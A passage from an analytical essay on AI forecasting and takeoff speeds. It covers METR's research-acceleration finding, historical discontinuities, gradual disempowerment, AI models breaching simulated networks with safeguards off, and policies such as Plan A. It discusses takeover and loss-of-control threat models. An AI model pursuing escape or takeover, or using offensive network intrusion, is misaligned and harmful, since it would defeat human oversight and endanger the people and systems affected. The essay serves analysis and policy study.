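METR's report also changed the views of people outside the AI 2027 group. In November, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defined "slow takeoff" in 2018, gave three days of talks on the situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, summarises Christiano's new view as very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants companies to pause until they are much better at security and at making AI do what people intend. Dwarkesh Patel,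 who interviewed Christiano for his podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030. In Defense One, Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on experts who had changed their views, under a headline saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

These changes of mind show how seriously well-informed people take METR's finding, but they add little evidence that it is correct and are not independent support for an early date. The people concerned were reacting largely to the same report, and most of them hadn't seen the redacted evidence either. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, they will all be wrong.

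Mowshowitz thinks people should have seen the acceleration coming, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing it for months. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, in the documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model. Many informed outsiders had expected much less, including the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks the large revisions in November correct an earlier failure to believe the companies.

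He also thinks some of the revisions went too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to large differences in when those events happen.

Stronger sceptics can point to the kinds of work AI has not yet done. METR measured tasks with clear answers and found that AI had not yet run an important training project by itself. In Narayanan and Kapoor's test, AI agents likewise handled the engineering but not the open-ended research. Both findings suggest that AI makes human researchers faster but can't replace their judgement. Progress could stay at about twice its old speed for years if that judgement is hard to automate. But if AI's judgement improves as steadily as its coding did, judgement will only be the last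 part of the work to be automated.

### What faster research means for the economy

Doubling the speed of AI research halves the wait for a new capability but has no direct effect on the delay before people use it. Suppose AI able to do most office work was eight years away at the old pace and would then take another ten years to spread. Doubling the pace brings the capability forward by four years, so the total falls from 18 years to 14, or by 22%. If AI took only one year to spread, the total would fall from nine years to five, or by 44%. Evidence that research has sped up therefore matters about twice as much to someone who expects quick adoption.

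If the acceleration compounds, the first part of the wait could shrink to almost nothing. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. In this example, the economy would still need ten years to absorb the results, unless the AI itself shortened that delay. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of AI progress into months, but says people disagree significantly about what measurements of AI's research ability imply.

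So far, the faster research has had little visible effect on how much people use AI. AI assisted only 6.3% of American working hours in the second quarter of 2026, more than six months after Anthropic's progress began to accelerate. The effect could still grow, because many of the models METR studied were still unreleased and companies take time to build products on the ones they can buy.

AI agents have improved sixteenfold on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that their progress extends beyond artificial test questions to paid work. But firms also need agents to be reliable before leaving them unsupervised, and Narayanan's team found that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. If faster research mainly raises accuracy, firms will keep paying people to check the agents' work. Making agents more reliable as well would remove one of the main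 reasons firms delay using them.

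## Can steady progress have sudden consequences?

A firm might refuse for five years to let AI agents work unsupervised because they make too many mistakes, then hand over most of the work within months once the error rate is low enough. This could happen even if the agents improved no faster in those months than before. So a continuous change can be fast, and its effects can arrive much faster than the change itself.

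### Whether AI will jump

Much of the debate about jumps measures them by economic growth. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier defined the speeds by how long a takeoff lasts, in his book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, a slow takeoff in his sense lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

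Christiano argued that people usually build a slightly worse version of an invention before they build the real thing. He thought AI slightly short of the most powerful kind would already transform the economy, so he expected economic growth to take years to rise from 50% a year to 100%. There is some historical support for this view. AI Impacts looked for times when world output had doubled without having already doubled over a period four times as long, and found none after 3000 BC. But estimates of ancient output are very rough, and the record contains only a few large accelerations.

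Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for over twenty years, expects a sudden jump in AI's capabilities. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his two main reasons. One is recursive self-improvement. The other is that humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees despite sharing about 95% of their DNA. He says this "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he said he expected the economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. If he is right, no one will see the years of extraordinary growth that Christiano's definition requires.

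Christiano responds to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for skill with technology, so a small change could improve that skill enormously. AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, so they are less likely to miss such an easy improvement. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a threshold that nobody knows how to look for.

*AI 2027* doesn't rely on a jump of this kind. When Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation of AI research would increase gradually, with no single discontinuous moment, the AI Futures Project agreed and wrote that "there are no discontinuities in our model". The model's curves are smooth but extremely steep. The project compares them to Mount Everest, where any two neighbouring points are at almost the same height, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Evidence that AI is improving smoothly therefore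 counts much more against Yudkowsky's forecast than against *AI 2027*.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts also searched the history of technology for discontinuities, to learn how often they happen. Several people worked on the search between 2015 and 2019, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (2019). They asked the public for suggestions and, as Discover Magazine reported, offered to pay for good examples, ideally ones with measurements over time.

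AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If the record speed of some vehicle has been rising by 2 km/h a year and a new model adds 100 km/h, that is 50 years of progress at once. The researchers fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the data before each jump, and counted anything at least ten years ahead of the fitted trend as a discontinuity. Because some of the earlier trends were noisy or short, they also judged which jumps were clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

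*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a hundred years ahead, and another five clearly put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. By the best guess, a further 48 put a trend at least ten years ahead, but these were less certain. About a third of the trends had at least one clear jump of more than a hundred years, and such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

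Those shares are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that people had suggested as likely to be discontinuous. Grace treats the one-third figure as at best an upper bound. She also says that much of the data is unreliable and that the work involved many judgements. Only two of the trends, chess performance and image labelling, concerned AI, and neither had a substantial jump.

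The jumps most useful for forecasting are those caused by steady progress. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about 80 years when, in 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop across the Atlantic at about four times the record speed for a liner. Aeroplanes had also been improving for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing an ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

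Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957, cutting the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel very fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace thinks someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this. A forecaster who looked only at the record for crossing the Atlantic, which aeroplanes held, would have had no warning.

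The size of a jump also depends on the curve a forecaster expects. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend in warship size. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that world output over the past 10,000 years also roughly follows a hyperbola. Two forecasters could therefore see the same burst of growth from AI and disagree about whether it broke the trend.

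A sudden jump in a measurement doesn't have to matter to anyone. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for about a month in 1858, was a huge advance for short messages, but a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Conversely, penicillin mattered enormously, yet AI Impacts found no abrupt drop in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated. Nuclear weapons both made a jump and mattered. They had about 4,500 times the explosive effect of the same weight of TNT, whereas a thousand years of work on chemical explosives had only raised explosive effect from 0.5 times that of TNT to about 2 times. Even so, nuclear weapons weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

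Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a change in the rate of later progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees AI jump ahead of its trend should expect it to keep improving at the new rate rather than wait for the old trend to catch up.

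### The last few per cent of a job

Even without any jump, steady automation can have an accelerating effect. Suppose AI does a share a of a job in negligible time, while people still need their usual time for the rest. The job then takes 1 − a of its original time, so it goes

1/(1 − a)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows what happens if AI takes over another 2.5% of the original job every year.

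| Year | Share of the job AI does | Speed of the whole job | Gain in speed over the next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 50% | 2 times | 5.3% |
| 30 | 75% | 4 times | 11% |
| 36 | 90% | 10 times | 33% |
| 38 | 95% | 20 times | 100% |
| 39.6 | 99% | 100 times | No human work left after five months |

For the first ten years, the gain stays below 3.5% a year, which would look like ordinary economic growth. Automating the first 1% of the job makes it only 1% faster, but going from 98% to 99% doubles its speed. Someone who measured only output could watch this process for 30 years and reasonably predict gradual change, even though AI was taking over the work at a constant rate.

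An economy that grew this way would even count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output doubles over the four years from year 32 to year 36, before it first doubles within one year, between years 38 and 39.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that gradual progress in AI can also fail Christiano's test. If the part of the economy driven by AI starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold every year, while everything else stays at 100, total output goes from 100.1 to 101, 110, 200 and then 1,100. It grows by less than 10% in the first two years, almost doubles in the third and more than quintuples in the fourth. AI's part grows at a constant rate, but it has little effect on the total until it is large, just as cotton had little effect on British industry in 1770.

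Both illustrations leave out reasons why the sudden speedup at the end might never come. For example, the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. If AI takes over 2.5% of the remaining human work each year, instead of 2.5% of the original job, the first year is the same, but the job's speed keeps growing at 2.6% a year instead of accelerating. After 40 years, AI does 64% of the job, and the job gets done only 2.8 times as fast.

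People may also always have to do some tasks, perhaps because the law requires a human signature or customers want to deal with a person. If those tasks make up 5% of the job, the whole job can never be done more than 20 times as fast, and if they make up 20%, the limit is five times.

Automation also creates new work. Suppose that for every two hours of work AI takes over, people find one new hour of work that only they can do. Once AI has taken over the whole original job, people still work half as many hours as before, so the job is only twice as fast. But AI may soon take over the new work too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI gave human reviewers more code to check, and automated tools then took over much of the checking. Whether the share of work left to people can approach zero depends on whether AI can learn any task, which theahura and Narayanan disagree about.

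Current adoption figures can't settle this question. AI now assists with 6.3% of American working hours. Even if it did that work instantly, work as a whole would go only about 7% faster. The table would lead us to expect a speedup this small early in a process that ends abruptly, but we would also expect it early in one that levels off.

### Slow causes and quick outcomes

The political scientist Paul Pierson sorted causes and outcomes by how long each takes. A tornado forms and does its damage quickly. A meteorite strikes in a moment, but the extinctions it causes may continue for a very long time. Pressure builds along a fault for centuries before an earthquake releases it in seconds. With global warming, both the cause and the outcome are slow. AI forecasts can be sorted the same way.

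| Cause | Outcome | Pierson's example | Matching AI forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | Quick | Tornado | Yudkowsky's jump, followed at once by disaster |
| Quick | Slow | Meteorite | Davidson's fast takeoff, with slower adoption |
| Slow | Quick | Earthquake | Steady automation that reaches its last few per cent |
| Slow | Slow | Global warming | Narayanan and Kapoor's decades of diffusion |

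The scenario in *AI 2027* resembles a tornado, which forms quickly, if its cause is the few months in which AI takes over AI research, but an earthquake, which builds slowly, if its cause is the decades of growth in computing power that made those months possible. Historians of the French Revolution face the same choice when they decide whether to explain it by the events of July 1789 or by the depression that began fifteen years earlier.

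Someone who expects AI's impact to come suddenly, like an earthquake, won't find much comfort in quiet years, because pressure builds up in those years too. But quiet years don't prove that pressure is building. Geologists can measure the strain in rock, whereas nobody has an equally good measure of how close AI is to doing a whole job. Until someone does, people could make the same claim about any technology that has so far disappointed them.

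### Losses that may be permanent

Slow change can also be dangerous if people can't reverse it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) without assuming a sudden leap in ability or an AI that plots to take power. Governments have had to consider their citizens' interests partly because they needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies have needed people as workers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, governments and companies can increasingly ignore what people want.

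Competition would push them in that direction even if nobody wanted the result. A company that kept its human managers would lose business to one that didn't. Losing human control in one area would also make it harder to keep it elsewhere. For example, companies that no longer depended on human workers could use their wealth to influence the law. By the time most people objected, they might have no labor or taxes left to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

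Oil-rich countries provide a partial test, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people. Political scientists have long argued that this makes rulers less answerable to citizens, and several oil states fit the argument well. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. So strong institutions may survive when a government stops depending on its citizens' work, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

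Critics, including the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubt that people would lose influence in this way if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted at little extra cost. People could ask their own AI systems to warn them that they were losing influence and to help them keep it. Greenblatt worries more about a small group using AI to seize power. The objection is strong where people own capable AI and have time to act on its advice. It is weaker where companies compete, because an AI that faithfully served a company's owners might still advise them to replace the staff, and every rival's AI could give the same advice.

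In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, from accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, mass surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. None would destroy a society alone, but they interact and gradually weaken it, until a shock it could once have survived makes it collapse. In Pierson's terms this is an earthquake, because the causes build slowly but the outcome comes quickly. Gradual disempowerment is closer to global warming, where the outcome is slow too.

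The weak point in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is the claim that harms accumulate faster than people repair them. Societies also respond to damage. After a bad cyberattack, for example, companies buy better security and legislators change the rules. After most past collapses, new states formed and populations recovered, so a collapse caused by AI would need some further reason to be permanent. The hypothesis would be more convincing if similar shocks were doing more damage over time, and researchers could look for that without waiting for a catastrophe.

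### Two thresholds in 2026

Two events in 2026 show how abruptly AI can start succeeding at something it used to fail. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran the simulation and then built harder networks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

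A model can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding without a jump in its underlying ability. Suppose an intrusion takes 50 steps in a row and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.5% of its attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 61%, and at 99.9% in 95%. Each improvement cuts the error rate by the same proportion, nine-tenths. This is only an illustration, since real agents can often try again after a mistake, but pass-or-fail results can make steady improvement look sudden. They can also hide a real jump. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), called the result a step change, but the test scores alone can't show whether the underlying ability changed as abruptly.

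The simulation also left out much of what slows attackers down. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that the model's safeguards were off, and that a setup error gave it a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. These figures help show how cheap an attack might become, but they don't measure how often people will carry one out.

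Real attacks seem to have risen later and less abruptly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief warned of an "unprecedented rise" in attacks in the coming months (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts still saw no increase in the exploitation of software flaws to match the number being discovered. Three weeks later, the Centre said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

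According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers behind that rise exploited well-known weaknesses, largely with widely available software and cheap AI models. They became faster and more persistent at something they could already do. The rise therefore doesn't seem to have come from abilities like those in the Zero Energy test. The Centre gave no figure for it, so it is hard to say how large it was.

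Mathematics crossed its threshold on a larger scale. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. By this AI Impacts measure, 32 of the top 100 problems were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

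AI had been getting better at mathematics for some time before that. In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But even large improvements at that level don't shorten a list of unsolved research problems. The list gets shorter only when AI can do something that mathematicians haven't managed, and then many problems can be solved at around the same time. Like the range of early aeroplanes, AI's mathematical ability had to pass a certain point before it could affect the list.

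### Whether the economy has thresholds like these

An AI that usually fails can still be useful in mathematics, because a proof has to be found only once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems after its model had tried about 4,000, a success rate of about 9%. Many of the results came with proofs that a computer could check. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI paid between $1,100 and $11,000 per result.

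An insurer couldn't use a system that settled 9% of claims correctly unless the insurer could easily tell which ones were correct. Most paid work falls between the easiest and the hardest to check. A programmer can run tests on code, but a manager may wait years to find out whether a reorganisation was a good idea. AI is likely to become useful first in work where people can easily discard its failures, and much later where each failure harms a customer.

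Computer security has both kinds of work. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that attackers get a clear signal when they succeed and lose little when they fail. Defenders often can't tell whether an action has worked, and they have to act on live systems, where a mistake may cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. Martin reports that Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. Slow organisations would delay the defence more than the attack, as in Chan and colleagues' example of viruses and vaccines.

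Solving a problem also doesn't put the solution to use. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has followed the AI results closely, knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October papers. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he has no doubt that some of the ideas would have practical value if mathematicians came to understand them, and he accepts that AI could take over understanding and applying them too. If people do that work, the effects of a six-month burst in mathematics may reach the economy over many years.

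The jumps caused by thresholds in individual tasks can also average out. Suppose an economy has 1,000 tasks, and each switches overnight from being done entirely by humans to being done entirely by AI. If the switches are spread evenly over 20 years, about 50 tasks change each year, and the total looks smooth even though every affected worker experiences a sudden change. Grace would have expected narrow, jumpy trends to combine into smooth ones like this, but she notes that a single fast-growing technology has sometimes overtaken everything else and sharply bent the broader trend, as rockets did.

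The 1,000 dates would bunch together if the tasks all depended on the same improvement in AI. One general-purpose model serves many occupations, so an increase in reliability could make it usable for claims handling, bookkeeping and contract review in the same year. Events in 2026 give this possibility some support, because general-purpose models reached important thresholds in mathematics and computer security within months of each other. But both fields suit AI unusually well, since the work is digital and success is fairly easy to recognise.

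The shared obstacle might also be legal. If courts held firms fully responsible for any AI decision that no employee had checked, firms might keep checkers in thousands of different jobs. A change in liability law, or a decision by insurers to cover unchecked work, could then remove many of those jobs within a few years, even if AI had hardly improved. No one could predict the timing of such a change by measuring AI's abilities, because it would depend on when legislators or insurers acted.

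## How the choice of timescale changes a forecast and its advice

Suppose a health ministry runs 200 hospitals and asks two forecasters how AI will affect the hospitals by 2040. The forecasters have read the same evidence, and both expect AI to keep improving.

The event forecaster begins with the AI companies. She expects AI to take over AI research in about 2028, and to become better than specialists at diagnosis and prescribing within two years of that. She thinks that by 2032 hospitals will leave most of these decisions to AI, because patients will do worse without it. She tells the ministry that it has until 2028 to prepare.

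The structural forecaster expects AI to write most hospital notes and letters by 2030 and to give a second opinion on most diagnoses by 2035. He thinks that in 2040 doctors will still sign the prescriptions, and waiting times will have fallen only in hospitals that have reorganised their work around AI.

| | Event forecast | Structural forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit studied | The few companies that build the most capable AI | The hospital, with its staff, insurers and regulators |
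| Main variables | Computing power, speed of AI research, ability at medical tasks | Staff time, liability, cost of reorganising, patients' trust |
| Precedents | AI's rapid success in mathematics and computer security in 2026; Ford's bomber factory | Electric motors in factories; Epic's sepsis tool |
| Indicators to watch | How much AI research AI does by itself; its error rate on whole cases | Share of decisions that no doctor checks; malpractice insurers' terms; patients treated per member of staff |
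| When it could fail | End of 2028, if people still direct most AI research; 2032, if doctors still decide | 2032, if most hospitals let AI prescribe without review; otherwise 2040 |
| Typical error | Missing slow adjustment and side effects | Missing thresholds |

The choice of unit matters most because it determines what a forecaster leaves out. On a Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo said that AI becomes so important in *AI 2027* that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI". The event forecaster can largely ignore how hospitals work if he is right, but otherwise she will know a lot about a handful of companies and have little advice for the ministry.

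She is also likely to miss slow adjustment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI often takes over parts of the work that weren't causing the delay, because earlier technology had already made them efficient. Instant scan results help little if the patient then waits three weeks for a bed. Her method also gives her no reason to ask what happens to junior doctors, who learn by making the diagnoses that AI would now make.

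The structural forecaster is more likely to miss a threshold. Suppose it costs $10 for a doctor to check an AI prescription, and an uncaught error costs the hospital $5,000 on average. Checking is worth the money as long as AI gets more than 0.2% of prescriptions wrong. If the error rate is 3.2% in 2026 and halves every year, it reaches 0.2% in 2030. Until then, doctors check every prescription. A forecaster who extended that record would predict that they still check every one in 2031, when checking would cost twice as much as it saved. The hospital would then have no financial reason to keep checking, though the law might still require a doctor's signature.

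He could avoid the mistake by watching both the error rate and hospital practice. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor planned something similar, which was to turn their public ranking of AI agents into an early-warning system. It would show when agents had become capable enough to transform a particular field, whether or not anyone in that field was using them yet.

### Advice without a deadline

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to aim for resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute divides resilience policies into four groups, three of which they expect to help however AI turns out. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds knowledge, for example by hiring technical experts into government. The third covers direct defences, including early-warning systems,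 protection for whistleblowers, and help for software makers who want to use AI against attackers.

The remaining policies include openly released models, competition between developers, and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they cautiously recommend them and want governments to be ready to change course.

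"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, its term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open models. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so the paper predicts that enforcement will become increasingly intrusive. If many products depended on a few approved models, one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A defence that relies on keeping a model secret also fails once the model leaks.

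Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help AI spread. In 2000 a US law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. Clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. The equivalent for hospitals might be a rule on who is liable when a doctor follows an AI's advice, along with money for digital records and training. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling a whole field "high-risk", because the tasks within it vary so much. A hospital that uses AI to read scanned forms shouldn't face the same rules as one that uses it to decide who gets surgery. They don't want governments to rush, though, and cite a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

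### Advice with a deadline

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, which it calls Plan A. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. On that forecast, an American president would have to choose the plan in 2028 or 2029.

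The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, says the forecasters expect the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then raise a limit on AI's abilities at the same rate, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They would use those AIs, under guard, to work out how to make a superintelligence do what people intend.

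The plan's pace depends on how long such a deal could last. Alexander points out that nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips might need a little over a decade to build a dangerous AI. After a few decades, ordinary university hardware might be enough. So the forecasters want to finish the work within ten or twenty years, and their plan slows AI down no more than they think necessary.

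They also plan for the possibility that the deal fails. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so a race that resumed in 2036 would be much faster than one in 2029. To prevent this, Kokotajlo wants both sides to destroy the data centres built under the agreement if it breaks down.

One reader objected to Plan A on the grounds that someone might discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and that the plan would require researchers to publish their discoveries. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if politicians would support them. The AI Futures Project also offers a stricter alternative, "Plan S", which one of the authors thought might even be better. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens.

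Like Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, Plan A calls for AI to spread widely. Kokotajlo would prefer AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last. He thinks that today's AI, with no further improvement, would change society as much as the internet did over 20 years. But his slowdown is still very fast by Narayanan and Kapoor's standards. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

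### The cost of acting on the wrong forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their objections to nonproliferation before Plan A existed, but most of the objections also apply to Plan A. The table shows the drawbacks or benefits each policy would have in each case.

| | AI spreads slowly, as a normal technology | AI brings a sharp break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience and diffusion | Benefits arrive sooner and society copes better with accidents. Some spending on precautions turns out to be unnecessary. | Open models and competition may have put dangerous AI beyond anyone's control. Governments have months to build inspections that take years. |
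| Plan A | Medicines and economic growth arrive late. Two governments control the world's AI chips because of a danger that never existed. | Researchers gain about ten years to make AI safe. The deal may still collapse, or the research may fail. |

If Plan A proved unnecessary, the two governments could lift the limit on AI's abilities, though that would come too late for patients who had needed a delayed drug. If AI escaped human control, there might be no way to recover. The usual method of weighing such risks compares expected costs. Let C be the cost of an unnecessary restriction, L the loss that a restriction would prevent if there were a sharp break, and p the probability of a break. Restricting AI is then worthwhile if

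p > C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times as large as C, restriction is worthwhile at any probability above 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this calculation because nobody has a set of similar past events, or a reliable model, from which to estimate p. Forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. In the example, people who put p at 0.1% and at 10% would reach opposite conclusions, and no evidence would settle who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that people with different values can accept and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

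That is a sensible test, but their own support for open models fails it. A government can withdraw a subsidy or repeal a rule, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Plan A, on the other side, also fails. Alexander writes that if AI only produces some impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and none of this matters. As a reader of Astral Codex Ten replied, it would matter, because the plan would have delayed those innovations for no reason.

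### What both groups agreed in 2025

In a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that, until then, people whose tasks AI took over could usually move to other tasks. Automating part of AI research would speed up the research overall, though not dramatically, because some other part would hold it back.

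They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within ten years. It would learn new tasks better than people could, so displaced workers would have no other jobs to move into. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed. They thought this scenario unlikely because they expected strong AGI to require a long process of real-world trial and error. The forecasters added that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, if it matched the best people at most jobs before it could do all of them.

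The policies they agreed on would suit the health ministry under either forecast. They recommended treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it might act against its developers' intentions, and not letting today's systems control anything critical on their own. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand AI. They thought using AI more widely in the economy was generally good and a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They took no position in the statement on open models or on a treaty to limit AI, the two policies that would do the most harm if the forecast behind them were wrong.

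### The predictions a year later

The signatories thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. One of their examples was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The prediction is on course, but it could hardly have failed, because the signatories only called this outcome possible. Their remark that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 could hardly fail either.

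In the same passage, Narayanan and Kapoor make the bolder claim that they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. This forecast is unusually specific given that they decline to describe 2035, and it would be wrong if strong AGI arrived within those 50 years.

All five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In mathematics, that prediction failed within about six months. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate difficult calculations. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof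 introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson.

The prediction has held up better outside mathematics so far. The agents that Narayanan and Kapoor's team tested in 2026 couldn't do open-ended AI research, and METR found that AI had not yet run a major model-training task independently. One would also expect the prediction to fail first in mathematics, since a proof needs no laboratory or patients, so Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that experiments will limit the speed of other sciences. A new drug that AI had designed, tested and improved with little human direction would be much stronger evidence against them than progress in mathematics.

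The forecasters no longer accept the statement's prediction that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. When they signed it, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. After METR's report on Anthropic, their group estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The two camps now disagree even about next year, so waiting for evidence should be easier, because some will arrive in 2027.

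### Scenarios at several speeds

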